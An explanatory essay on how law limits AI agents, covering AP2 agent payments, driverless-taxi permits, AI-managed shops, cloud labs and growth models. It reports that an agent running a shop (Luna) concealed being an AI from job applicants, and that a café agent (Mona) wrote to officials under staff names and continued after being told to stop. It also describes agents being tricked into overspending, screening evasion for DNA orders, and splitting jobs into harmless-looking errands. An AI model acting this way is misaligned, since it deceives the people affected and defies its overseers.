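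The chief executive and chief financial officer of an American listed company must personally certify its annual and quarterly reports. Federal securities rules forbid them from having someone else sign under a power of attorney, so presumably they cannot have software sign for them either. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

In the European Union, a qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. EU law defines the signer as a natural person, who must be able to keep the signing key under their sole control with a high level of confidence. An employee who gives an AI agent the PIN for that key undermines that control. A company can instead let software apply an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. The seal is not legally equivalent to a handwritten signature,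 so it cannot be used in place of one where a person has to sign.

### Buying a pair of boots through AP2

A payment can fail even when the contract is valid. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let shops and payment companies check an agent's authority. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, is now continuing the work. Visa and Mastercard launched their own schemes in 2025, which give an agent a payment token instead of the customer's card number.

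Suppose a shopper wants a pair of boots for no more than $200 and expects to be busy when they come back into stock. In the sequence from AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase goes like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open" mandates. The checkout mandate limits what it may buy and from which shops, and the payment mandate limits how it may pay.
2. A trusted screen shows the limits to the shopper, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The approval produces a digital signature on both mandates. They also name the agent's own key, so another agent cannot use them.
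3. The shopper leaves. When the boots are available, the agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents.
4. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact cart.
5. The company that holds the shopper's card details checks the payment mandates and issues a token for the purchase.
6. The shop checks that the checkout mandate matches its cart and respects the shopper's limits. Its payment processor then checks that the token belongs to this cart, and both issue signed receipts.

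The example mandate in AP2's *Payment Mandate* sets a $200 maximum, permits one shop and expires after one hour, and the agent spends $199. A mandate can also restrict which card is used, the payment date, the number of repeat purchases and the total budget. A shop that is unsure what the shopper wants can require the shopper to return and approve the finished cart.

The agent is a language model that an attacker might trick, so AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary, predictable software to run the trusted screen and perform every check. If an attacker persuades the agent to spend $900, the company holding the card details should refuse to issue the token.

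These checks don't show whether the agent chose well. Boots in the wrong size pass every check unless the shopper included the size in the limits. The signature also isn't always the shopper's. In one version of AP2, the agent's provider signs with its own key, so the shop has to trust that the provider obtained the shopper's consent.

AP2's *Implementation Considerations* describes the protocol as constraining agents that need not be trustworthy. Yet one protection against paying twice is an instruction to the agent not to present another open mandate until it receives a rejection. A dishonest or faulty agent could ignore that instruction, so the payment company should keep its own record of used mandates. Developers could also misread the spending limit, because the payment documentation defines it in whole cents but gives 100.50 in a short example. Software that read 20,000 cents as dollars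 would turn a $200 limit into $20,000.

### Who pays for the wrong boots

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the user, the agent's developer, the merchant and several payment companies as parties who might be accountable for a mistaken purchase, but it doesn't assign accountability to any of them. The signed mandates and receipts are evidence in a dispute, and the outcome depends on existing payment and consumer law.

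| What happened | US debit account | EU payment account |
|---|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen card or login | The customer loses at most $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft | The customer loses at most €50, unless they were dishonest or grossly negligent |
| The agent exceeds the customer's instructions | The customer probably bears the loss | It depends on whether the customer consented to the payment in the way agreed with the bank |
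| The agent keeps to its limits but buys the wrong boots | The customer bears the loss unless the shop takes them back | The customer can usually return them within 14 days |

Under an American rule that predates AI, a customer who gives a relative a debit card and PIN is liable for whatever the relative spends, including more than they agreed, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The customer is probably also liable when an AI agent overspends, even though an agent is not a person. Either the developer counts as the person to whom the customer gave access, or the agent is merely a tool and the customer made the payment. A limit that the payment system enforces therefore protects the customer much better than an instruction to the agent.

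The outcome is less clear if a web page tricks the agent into paying a thief. The customer can argue that the thief made an unauthorized transfer, and the bank can reply that the customer's own software sent it. American customers who pay by credit card also have the right to dispute charges for goods that never arrive or are not what the seller agreed to supply. That right doesn't help if the shop sent what the agent ordered.

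European law makes it harder for an AI agent to pay on its own. Strong customer authentication requires at least two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For an online payment, the approval must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, and a mandate to spend up to $200 at any of five shops doesn't specify either.

Subscriptions avoid repeated approvals because the customer authenticates once and the merchant starts each later payment. AP2 purchases might work the same way, but the customer's agent decides when to buy, so it is doubtful that the merchant starts the payment. A bank that skips required authentication generally has to bear the loss if the payment was unauthorized, which gives it a reason to ask the customer to approve the payment.

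Regulators have so far dealt only indirectly with who pays for AI agents' mistakes. In January 2025 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed interpreting the electronic-transfer rules to cover newer ways of paying, then withdrew the proposal in May. That August it asked who may act as a consumer's "representative" in requesting financial data, which could affect agents but does not settle that question. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on new payment rules that would make banks responsible for more impersonation fraud. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review in January 2026 of how AI, including agents acting for consumers, could change retail finance.

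### Money and companies without a human owner

The money in all these purchases belongs to someone else, because an AI system cannot own money. Ownership is a legal right, and only a legal person, meaning a human or an entity such as a company, can hold one. American rules add a practical barrier by requiring banks to identify an individual who controls a company when the company opens an account.

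Software can control money without owning it. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend from it, and the network does not check whether the key's holder is human. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media following. Legally, the money presumably belonged to the chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, and the chatbot could not have sued if someone had stolen it.

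The law already treats companies as legal persons, and in 2014 the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed that software could run one. A person would set up a limited liability company, adopt an operating agreement that commits the company to follow a program's decisions, give the company some money, and resign as its only member. The company could then own property and make contracts without a human owning or controlling it.

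Critics such as Matthew Scherer doubted that courts would accept this reading of company law. Under the model statute that many states follow, a company dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern suggested possible ways around this, including using states with more permissive rules and having two companies own each other. Ordinary corporations are less suitable because Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. Wyoming has allowed limited liability companies managed by algorithm since 2021, but it designed them for online groups with members.

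Some states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of the natural environment. Supporters of these laws worry that a developer could blame a legally separate AI system that has no money to pay victims. That worry is reasonable, but an underfunded company creates much the same problem today. Compulsory insurance or a minimum amount of capital would address it more directly.

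These laws don't affect ordinary automated contracts, because an electronic agent binds its user without being a person. They also don't clearly prevent a company with human owners from letting software make all its decisions. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would go further by barring AI from owning property or serving as a company's director, officer or manager. A human manager who approved everything the software recommended would still appear to comply with the bill.

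## Physical access through machines and hired people

A company can let software make all its decisions, but it still needs physical work done, such as moving stock from a delivery van to a shelf. AI can act on the physical world through a machine it controls, such as a car, or through a person who follows its instructions. A machine that moves among the public usually needs a permit, but a person running an errand usually doesn't, so hiring people looks like an easy way to avoid the permit requirement.

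### California's permits for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the fullest example of governments authorizing AI to act by itself. In California, a company needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put the cars on the road and from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV's permits come in three stages:

1. Testing with a safety driver, who sits at the wheel and can take over.
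2. Testing with nobody at the wheel.
3. Deployment, which opens the cars to the public.

Under rules that the California DMV approved on April 28, 2026, a manufacturer of autonomous vehicles must drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage. For heavy trucks, which the earlier rules excluded, the requirement is 500,000 miles, according to Mishra (2026). The manufacturer must also submit "a structured safety case" covering hardware, software and operations, as Fredly (2026) reports in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*.

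The mileage requirement is a weak test on its own. American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every 500,000 miles, so an average driver would have about a 90% chance of finishing 50,000 miles without one. The requirement can catch a system that fails often, but the safety case has to address rarer dangers. Companies also drive much more than the minimum. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) reports that their test driving totaled more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

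The state can also take a permit away. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information. The suspension took all of Cruise's driverless cars in California off the road at once.

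### Who counts as the driver

California law defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, whoever "causes the autonomous technology to engage". For a driverless taxi, that seems to mean the company rather than the passenger. Texas law explicitly treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, and considers the system itself licensed to operate the vehicle while it is engaged.

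In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless taxi for an illegal U-turn but didn't write a ticket because there was no human driver to give it to. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance instead. This makes a company accountable, and it can lose its permit but, unlike a reckless driver, can't go to prison.

Some places still require a person in the car. New York City's first permit for testing autonomous cars, issued in August 2025, required a trained specialist behind the wheel. A company may also keep someone in the car by choice. In spring 2026, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reported that only a limited number of Tesla's taxis in Austin ran without a human safety backstop, though Texas didn't require one. Either way, the company pays for a person in each of these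 cars and loses most of the saving on labour.

### Trips, miles and crashes

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, runs the largest driverless-taxi service in the United States. On November 4, 2026, it had about 4,000 vehicles and was providing more than 500,000 trips a week across 14 cities, according to the research firm Sacra. That is about 18 trips a day per vehicle.

It is hard to tell how fast Waymo's service is growing. Waymo (2025) counted more than 14 million trips in 2025 and expected to reach a million a week by the end of 2026. The company announced 500,000 trips a week in March and was still reporting "over half a million" in November. But FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million by late November. Trips may have become longer, the cars may be driving more miles empty, or the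 November trip figure may be out of date.

The main safety study, by Waymo's own researchers (Kusano et al., 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*), compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury.

The comparison group was ordinary traffic on similar streets, with adjustments for where Waymo drives and for minor crashes that people never report. That traffic included drunk drivers, tired drivers and old cars, so the study doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than people driving recent car models. Some of those drivers were presumably still tired or drunk, but the age of their cars can't explain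 the gap.

Neither study can measure deaths. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average drivers would be expected to cause fewer than one in 56.7 million miles. At its present rate, Waymo drives 100 million miles about every 17 weeks, so better evidence should come soon. Crash rates also don't capture dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been passing stopped school buses.

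### Agents that hire people for errands

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for tasks that need a body. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photos and attending events among these tasks. Most of them require no licence, and the agent may not need a bank account because it can pay in cryptocurrency.

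At first the site offered little work. It claimed more than 70,000 registered humans, but researchers found only 83 visible profiles, according to Landes's *Rent-a-Human*. A $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office drew 30 applicants but remained undone. Even that errand may have needed some authorization, since a post office can ask anyone collecting a held parcel for identification. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

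Rentahuman now says its work includes an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat and data collection for AI and robotics companies. Many of its customers are therefore probably businesses with human managers rather than AI agents acting independently.

### Two shops with AI managers

An agent can hire people without a special marketplace. Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI by letting it run businesses, began with vending machines. In 2025 one of its agents went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters talked it into giving away its inventory.

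In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an agent called Luna, which had a $100,000 budget and instructions to make a profit. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* describes how Luna chose the stock, haggled with suppliers, arranged the internet service and hired a muralist. Luna also advertised for staff on Indeed, interviewed around 20 people by video with its camera off, and hired two. It didn't tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked, on the grounds that disclosure would deter good candidates. The muralist, who also didn't know at first, said the experience "felt a bit like a scam."

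A second agent, Mona, has run a café in Stockholm since April. Between them, the two businesses relied on people and companies for several kinds of authority:

| Matter | What the agent did | What people or a company supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | Luna fitted out the shop | A person signed the three-year lease |
| Money | Luna paid suppliers by card | Andon Labs opened the bank account and approves large purchases |
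| Employment | Both agents chose the staff | Andon Labs is the legal employer |
| Permits | Mona applied to serve food and put seats outside | A company, Vectorview AB, operates the café |
| Dismissal | Luna recommended it | Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out |

Luna told NBC News by email that its job included "signing the lease". Leah Stamm, an Andon Labs employee, corrected this, explaining that some documents needed ink signatures and a notary. California doesn't generally require a notary for a shop lease, so some of these requirements probably came from the landlord rather than the law.

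In Stockholm, the barriers depended partly on how each website worked. Many Swedish services require BankID, a digital identity tied to a person. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the police website for outdoor seating permits did not require it, so the AI, Mona, could apply there itself. Mona submitted a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision before granting the permit.

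Mona also wrote to the city's alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name, because it expected a human name to get a faster reply. After the company told it to stop, it used another colleague's name, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is worse than an ordinary false signature on an email because Swedish alcohol licences depend on the suitability of the people behind the business, and officials need to know who they are.

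The dismissal in August shows how much Luna still relied on its owners. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. Luna recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Lukas Petersson, a co-founder, thought a human boss would have acted much sooner.

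Neither business has done well. By September, Luna's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" with an AI that has a checklist. The café took in about $4,700 in its first two weeks, including about $1,270 from two unusual deals, one for prepaid free coffees and one for the right to name a pastry. By November it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI model cost as much as the café took in or more, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

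A lack of authority doesn't explain these losses. Luna had premises, staff, a card and a good location, but filled the shop with things few people wanted. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. Andon Labs chose Luna's model partly for its low cost, so a stronger model might do better.

Andon Labs presents the shops as research rather than commercial ventures, and it protects its own staff with guaranteed pay. Willison objects that suppliers and police officers never agreed to take part, and thinks a human should approve any action that affects outsiders. Human approval would protect outsiders but bring back the review work that an autonomous manager is meant to remove. In September, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to other organizations, starting with a waiting list.

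### Laboratories that take orders online

A cloud laboratory runs experiments that customers design elsewhere. The customer sends instructions as code, technicians load the materials, and robots do most of the mixing, heating and measuring. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko et al., 2023) describes an AI system that planned chemical reactions and ran them on automated equipment.

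In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment. GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells, learned from the results over six rounds, and cut the cost of production by 40%. Software checked each design beforehand, but only to make sure the robots could physically carry it out.

Checks for danger happen at other points. A cloud laboratory normally requires a contract and can refuse a job. Many manufacturers of custom DNA compare orders with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is. These checks have gaps. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. A team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI-redesigned toxins could also get past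 screening software. After the makers updated the software, it still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

### What a hired person can't supply

An agent can hire someone to water plants or photograph a building without official permission. If the work needs a licence, the agent can hire a licence holder, such as an electrician. That satisfies the law, but the electrician can refuse unsafe work and is accountable for what they do. Conyngham faced a similar limit with his dog's vaccine, because the vets who injected it needed ethics approval as well as their own qualifications.

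Paying an ordinary worker doesn't get them into a controlled site or give them lawful access to a controlled substance. American airports check a worker's background before issuing a badge for secure areas. Laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, and the FBI must do a security assessment of anyone with access. A worker could lie or lend an AI agent their badge, but a human employer could also bribe them to do this.

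AI makes it easier to divide a job into errands that each look harmless. One person buys a part, another collects a package, and a third delivers it. None of them knows the purpose. Someone who unknowingly helps with a crime usually lacks the intent needed for a conviction. The law can treat the person who used them as the offender, but an AI agent isn't a person, and whoever set it up may not have intended the crime either.

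Splitting up a job works best against checks that examine one order at a time, as the influenza test showed. It works less well against rules on possession, because whoever ends up with the finished material needs the registration, no matter how many strangers helped assemble it.

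## How far the line limits AI's effect on the economy and on research

An AI agent can hire a stranger to deliver building plans to a permit office, but the builder still has to wait for the permit. How much that wait holds back the whole job depends on its share of the total time.

### What one slow step does to a fast process

Suppose a job takes nine days of preparing documents and one day of review by an authorized person. If AI makes the preparation 20 times faster, it takes 0.45 days. The review still takes a day, so the whole job takes 1.45 days instead of ten, which is about 6.9 times faster.

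To put this generally, let r be the share of the original time that needs an authorized human, and let k be how many times faster the rest becomes. If the job originally took one unit of time, the human part still takes r and the rest takes (1 − r)/k, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k)

As k grows, (1 − r)/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/r. If r is 10%, no AI system can make the job more than ten times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program that must run partly in sequence.

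| Share of time needing a human (r) | Rest 5 times faster | Rest 20 times faster | Rest instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8 | 16.8 | 100 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |

Once the rest of the job is fast, shortening the human review helps more than improving the AI. If the review took half a day, the whole job would take 0.95 days, a speed-up of 10.5 times. That is slightly more than the speed-up from an infinitely fast AI with a full day's review.

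### When the formula misleads

The formula treats r as fixed, but people can change it. If the reviewer stops reading and clicks "approve", the ten-day job takes 0.45 days, a 22-fold speed-up. A human still signs, as the law requires, but no longer checks the work. A required sign-off reliably slows AI only where the signer has a reason to spend time on it, such as liability for mistakes.

In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, Chang (2026) expects AI to increase the total amount of legal work. Chang draws on William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that using a resource more efficiently tends to raise total consumption of it. If the same happens to paperwork, more of it will reach the step that requires formal authorization, and the queue there could grow.

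Suppose the reviewer can handle an average of two files a day and receives one. If files arrive at random and vary in difficulty, a standard formula from queueing theory puts the average time for waiting and review at 1 ÷ (2 − 1), or one day. If easier preparation raises arrivals to 1.9 files a day, the average becomes 1 ÷ (2 − 1.9), or ten days. The office then finishes nearly twice as many files, but the whole job takes 10.45 days on average, slightly longer than before anyone used AI.

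The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another, but Paul Conyngham's ethics application and vaccine manufacture did not. It covers only jobs that people were already doing, so it leaves out the gain to someone who would otherwise have had no help.

### Feasible and deployable work in finance

Working out r for a real industry is hard because nobody records which minutes of a job need an authorized person. Backman and Makridis (2026), in *Capable but Not Deployable*, tried a related measurement for finance, where work has to pass review, documentation, confidentiality controls and human sign-off before a company can use it. They took 2,199 tasks in 99 finance and insurance occupations from O*NET, a US government database of what workers in each occupation do. Eight leading AI models scored every task, using prompts that first covered only AI's capability, then added the setting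 of the finance industry, and finally named the regulations involved.

The added context lowered the average feasibility score by about a fifth, and scores from all eight models fell. The drop was largest for regulated jobs that deal with clients, such as lending and financial advice, and smallest for marketing, software and support. Scores also varied more between models as the prompts added context, so the models were more consistent on what AI can do than on what a bank can use.

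Backman and Makridis then looked at share prices, using companies' staffing before ChatGPT to estimate how much of each company's work fell under the markdown. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, the half of companies with larger markdowns underperformed the other half by roughly 25 percentage points, after adjusting for the market. Sorting companies only by technical exposure to AI produced no gap.

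The share-price result is suggestive at best. Backman and Makridis do not present it as causal, since they have one event and few separate parts of the industry to compare. The period also included the American bank failures of spring 2023, which could have hurt lenders regardless of AI. The markdown reflects AI models' opinions about institutions rather than what any bank has deployed. Naming a regulation in a prompt might lower a score even where compliance is easy. A 20% reduction in a feasibility score also doesn't mean that 20% of the time needs a human, so it would be wrong to use that figure as r in the formula.

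### How much working time the law restricts

*Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026) covers the whole US economy. It uses three AI models to classify 23,850 work activities in 923 occupations by the thinking, physical work and permission each requires. It then weights the results by how much time American workers spend on each activity.

| Restriction on using AI | Share of working time |
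|---|---|
| None, or only customers' preferences | 80.4% |
| Professional standards or serious liability | 11.5% |
| A statute | 8.0% |
| The act needs a person by definition, such as sworn testimony | 0.1% |

An estimated 44.7% of working time goes to purely digital tasks within current AI's reach. Excluding tasks restricted by statutes or professional standards lowers this to 40.2%, a drop of only about a tenth. Physical work is a much bigger obstacle, because 51.1% of working time involves at least some sensing, movement or handling in the physical world.

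Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga's explanation, the "thin chokepoint" thesis, is that the law restricts only a few acts in most licensed jobs. However, they asked whether a rule stops a *licensed professional* from using AI to help. When a doctor uses AI to interpret a scan, a licensed person is still doing the work, so the licence hardly counts as a barrier. It would count for much more if they had asked whether AI could do the job without the doctor.

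Their figure for licensed work is also uncertain. Within the same 18 occupations, the share of restricted tasks ranged from 11% to 44% depending on which model classified them. The finance study's larger markdown doesn't contradict the national estimate, since finance has more rules than most industries and the study marks down a score, while the national estimate is a share of hours. Both studies rely on AI models to judge what the rules permit, and neither checked those judgments against what workplaces do.

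### Growth when the slowest task governs

Restricted tasks could be a small share of the economy and still matter a great deal if the rest of the economy depended on them. Economists call such tasks weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds a growth model around them. Its key parameter is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even if the output of some tasks is unlimited.

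If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of costs, the model gives

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent equals one and the result is 1 ÷ (1 − s), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law with 1 − s in place of r. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gains smaller.

| Tasks with infinitely productive machines | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 |
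|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of the economy | 0.9% higher | 2% higher |
| Half of all paid labour, a third of the economy | 19% higher | 50% higher |
| Everything except 5% | 3.6 times as high | 20 times as high |

The second row is their rough stand-in for all work that can be done remotely on a computer, and they round its 19% down to 18%. Such modest gains have some historical support. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts Charles Jones's point that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, while American economic output per person kept growing at about 2% a year.

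The model treats tasks that the law reserves for people the same as tasks that machines can't do, so it can give a rough estimate of how much legal limits might reduce output. Suppose the 8% of working time that statutes restrict also makes up 8% of all costs, and machines do everything else, including physical work, without limit. With σ at 0.3, output could still roughly triple. If the law instead reserved the whole job of every licensed worker, or 21.6% of employment, output could nearly double. These estimates are crude because they use shares of working time and employment in place of shares of cost, and licensed workers often earn more than average. But they suggest that the legal line would become the economy's main constraint only after machines had taken over most physical work.

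How soon the line would matter depends on how fast automation proceeds. Jones and Tonetti simulated economies in which all tasks can eventually pass to machines and others in which 3% never can. When machines improve at their historical pace, the paths look the same for the next 75 years, with growth reaching only about 2.5% by 2075. When machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. At that faster pace, permanently reserving such tasks for people by law could make an enormous difference within a few decades.

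Some forecasters expect even faster change. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, mostly because its author expects automation to arrive sooner. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, in effect argues that growth speeds up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Faster AI progress alone doesn't settle this disagreement, which also depends on σ, and nobody has measured σ for an economy like the one they imagine.

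Legal limits barely feature in this literature. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation that allows for very rapid growth, omits rules that could reserve jobs such as lawyer and judge for humans, though its authors hoped to add them in later versions.

### Regulation as a speed limit

Rinehart argues that the law's many requirements for human involvement will determine how deeply AI changes the economy. He also cites research which found that lawyers' advantage comes more from handling procedures and institutional relationships than from abstract legal knowledge. That would make an AI system with excellent legal knowledge less useful than it sounds. Still, courts publish most of their procedures, and an AI system can learn those much more easily than it can build relationships with court staff.

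The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings and work around it, nearly 40 years after the first central generating station opened. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety further limits the speed of adoption in high-stakes work, and that regulators such as the FDA often enforce this limit.

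Their evidence for slow adoption is better than their evidence that the law causes it. They had listed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Many of the agencies and companies involved could have adopted newer methods without a licence. The company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in testing partly because it used information from the future: whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. That is a good reason for caution, but hospitals were already using the tool, so a lack of permission hadn't stopped them.

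Adoption also lags in jobs where few workers need a licence. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga cite Massenkoff and McCrory's finding that AI could in theory help with 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical jobs, while people were using Claude for only 33%. Other AI products would have covered some of the rest. But only 6.4% of workers in those jobs hold a licence, so most of the gap must come from habits, costs, unreliable output and the work of reorganizing, all of which would remain if licences were abolished.

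Litigation offers the strongest support for the view that the line substantially limits AI's effect. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks. Licensing and ownership rules restrict who can sell legal help, opponents use productivity gains against each other, and judges can decide only so many cases.

They illustrate the second bottleneck with discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Computers made documents much easier to search, but also created far more documents to demand. A defence lawyers' association estimated that the parties produce over 1,000 pages for every page shown at trial. The same could happen with AI, even if the law let it argue in court, because both sides would have it. Removing the licence requirement would therefore make legal work cheaper,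 but would not necessarily reduce the cost of winning a case.

The same article also contains a good argument that AI could expand legal work under the existing rules. When the legal-software company Clio surveyed its customers in 2017, it found that lawyers spent only 2.3 hours of an eight-hour day on billable work. They spent the rest finding clients, doing administration and chasing payment, none of which the law reserves for lawyers. If AI took over all of those tasks, a small firm's lawyers could do up to 3.5 times as much legal work.

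### Advice that needs no approval

The case that the line limits little has two premises, that advice carries most of the value and that approval becomes routine.

The first is true of many everyday problems. *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* reports that one of its authors used photographs and Claude to diagnose and repair household plumbing instead of calling a plumber. Customers often pay a tradesperson mainly for knowing which part to turn, and when an AI system supplies that knowledge, some of the work leaves the trade. Such cases rarely appear in statistics. The legal newsletter Brainyacts describes a businessman who handled a legal matter with AI, without any filing, bill or docket entry. Studies of court records will miss cases like this, though the anecdote can't show how common they are.

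The premise is weaker when the user needs someone else to act, as self-represented litigants' roughly unchanged success rates suggest. But people also did no better with AI's help in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots, where nobody needed authorization. Advice can therefore lose much of its value because the recipient can't use it well.

The second premise, that approval becomes routine, fits the Swedish breast-screening trial better than Utah's prescription pilot, where a doctor was still approving every renewal in August. If approval is quick only because the signer has stopped checking, the saving lasts until a serious mistake leads a court or an insurer to demand proper review again.

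Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga suppose that AI can help with 80% of a nurse's tasks and that the law restricts the other 20%. If each task takes the same time, the speed-up formula implies that each nurse could care for at most five times as many patients. That would transform nursing without removing any licensing requirement, but it would be far less than an unrestricted machine might achieve, so both sides could take the same result as support for their view.

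Licensing may also slow AI in a way that task-by-task estimates miss. The R Street Institute argues that licences keep out new businesses, which are often the ones that organize work around a new technology. For example, an established law firm can add AI to its usual routine and keep its prices, while a rival that would have built a cheaper service never opens. This seems plausible, particularly in the American states that bar non-lawyers from owning law firms, but R Street's evidence mostly concerns licensing in general, not AI.

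Criminals skip most of the authorized steps. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to adopt AI. Jones adds that weak links can make harm easier even as they slow growth, because damaging one essential link can disable the whole chain. The line restrains crimes that need controlled materials or equipment, such as making a biological weapon, but does little against an attack that happens entirely on computers.

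### AI research needs almost no licence

Nobody needs a professional licence to design a new AI model, write the code or publish the results. Laboratories also grant their own credentials, so if Anthropic wants Claude to start experiments on its computers, it can give Claude access the same day.

AI's role at Anthropic has grown very quickly. According to an October securities filing reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code that month, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models,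 so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

Producing 45 times as much code doesn't produce 45 times as much progress, because researchers still have to choose experiments, wait for training runs and find enough computing power. If writing code had taken half of a researcher's time and became 45 times faster, while everything else stayed the same, the formula gives an overall speed-up of just under two. Jones similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which ones to invert. Claude's growing share of research leadership suggests that AI is starting to make such choices too.

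The line still affects research through computing power. Laboratories need data centres, which require building permits, grid connections and a great deal of physical work. These steps limit research even though no official reviews the research itself.

A government can also restrict users' access to a finished model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Such controls affect customers more than researchers, because a laboratory that can't sell a model can still use it to write code and design the next one, unless the order also covers internal use.

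Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed rules that would apply to the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. Congress has not enacted any of these proposals.

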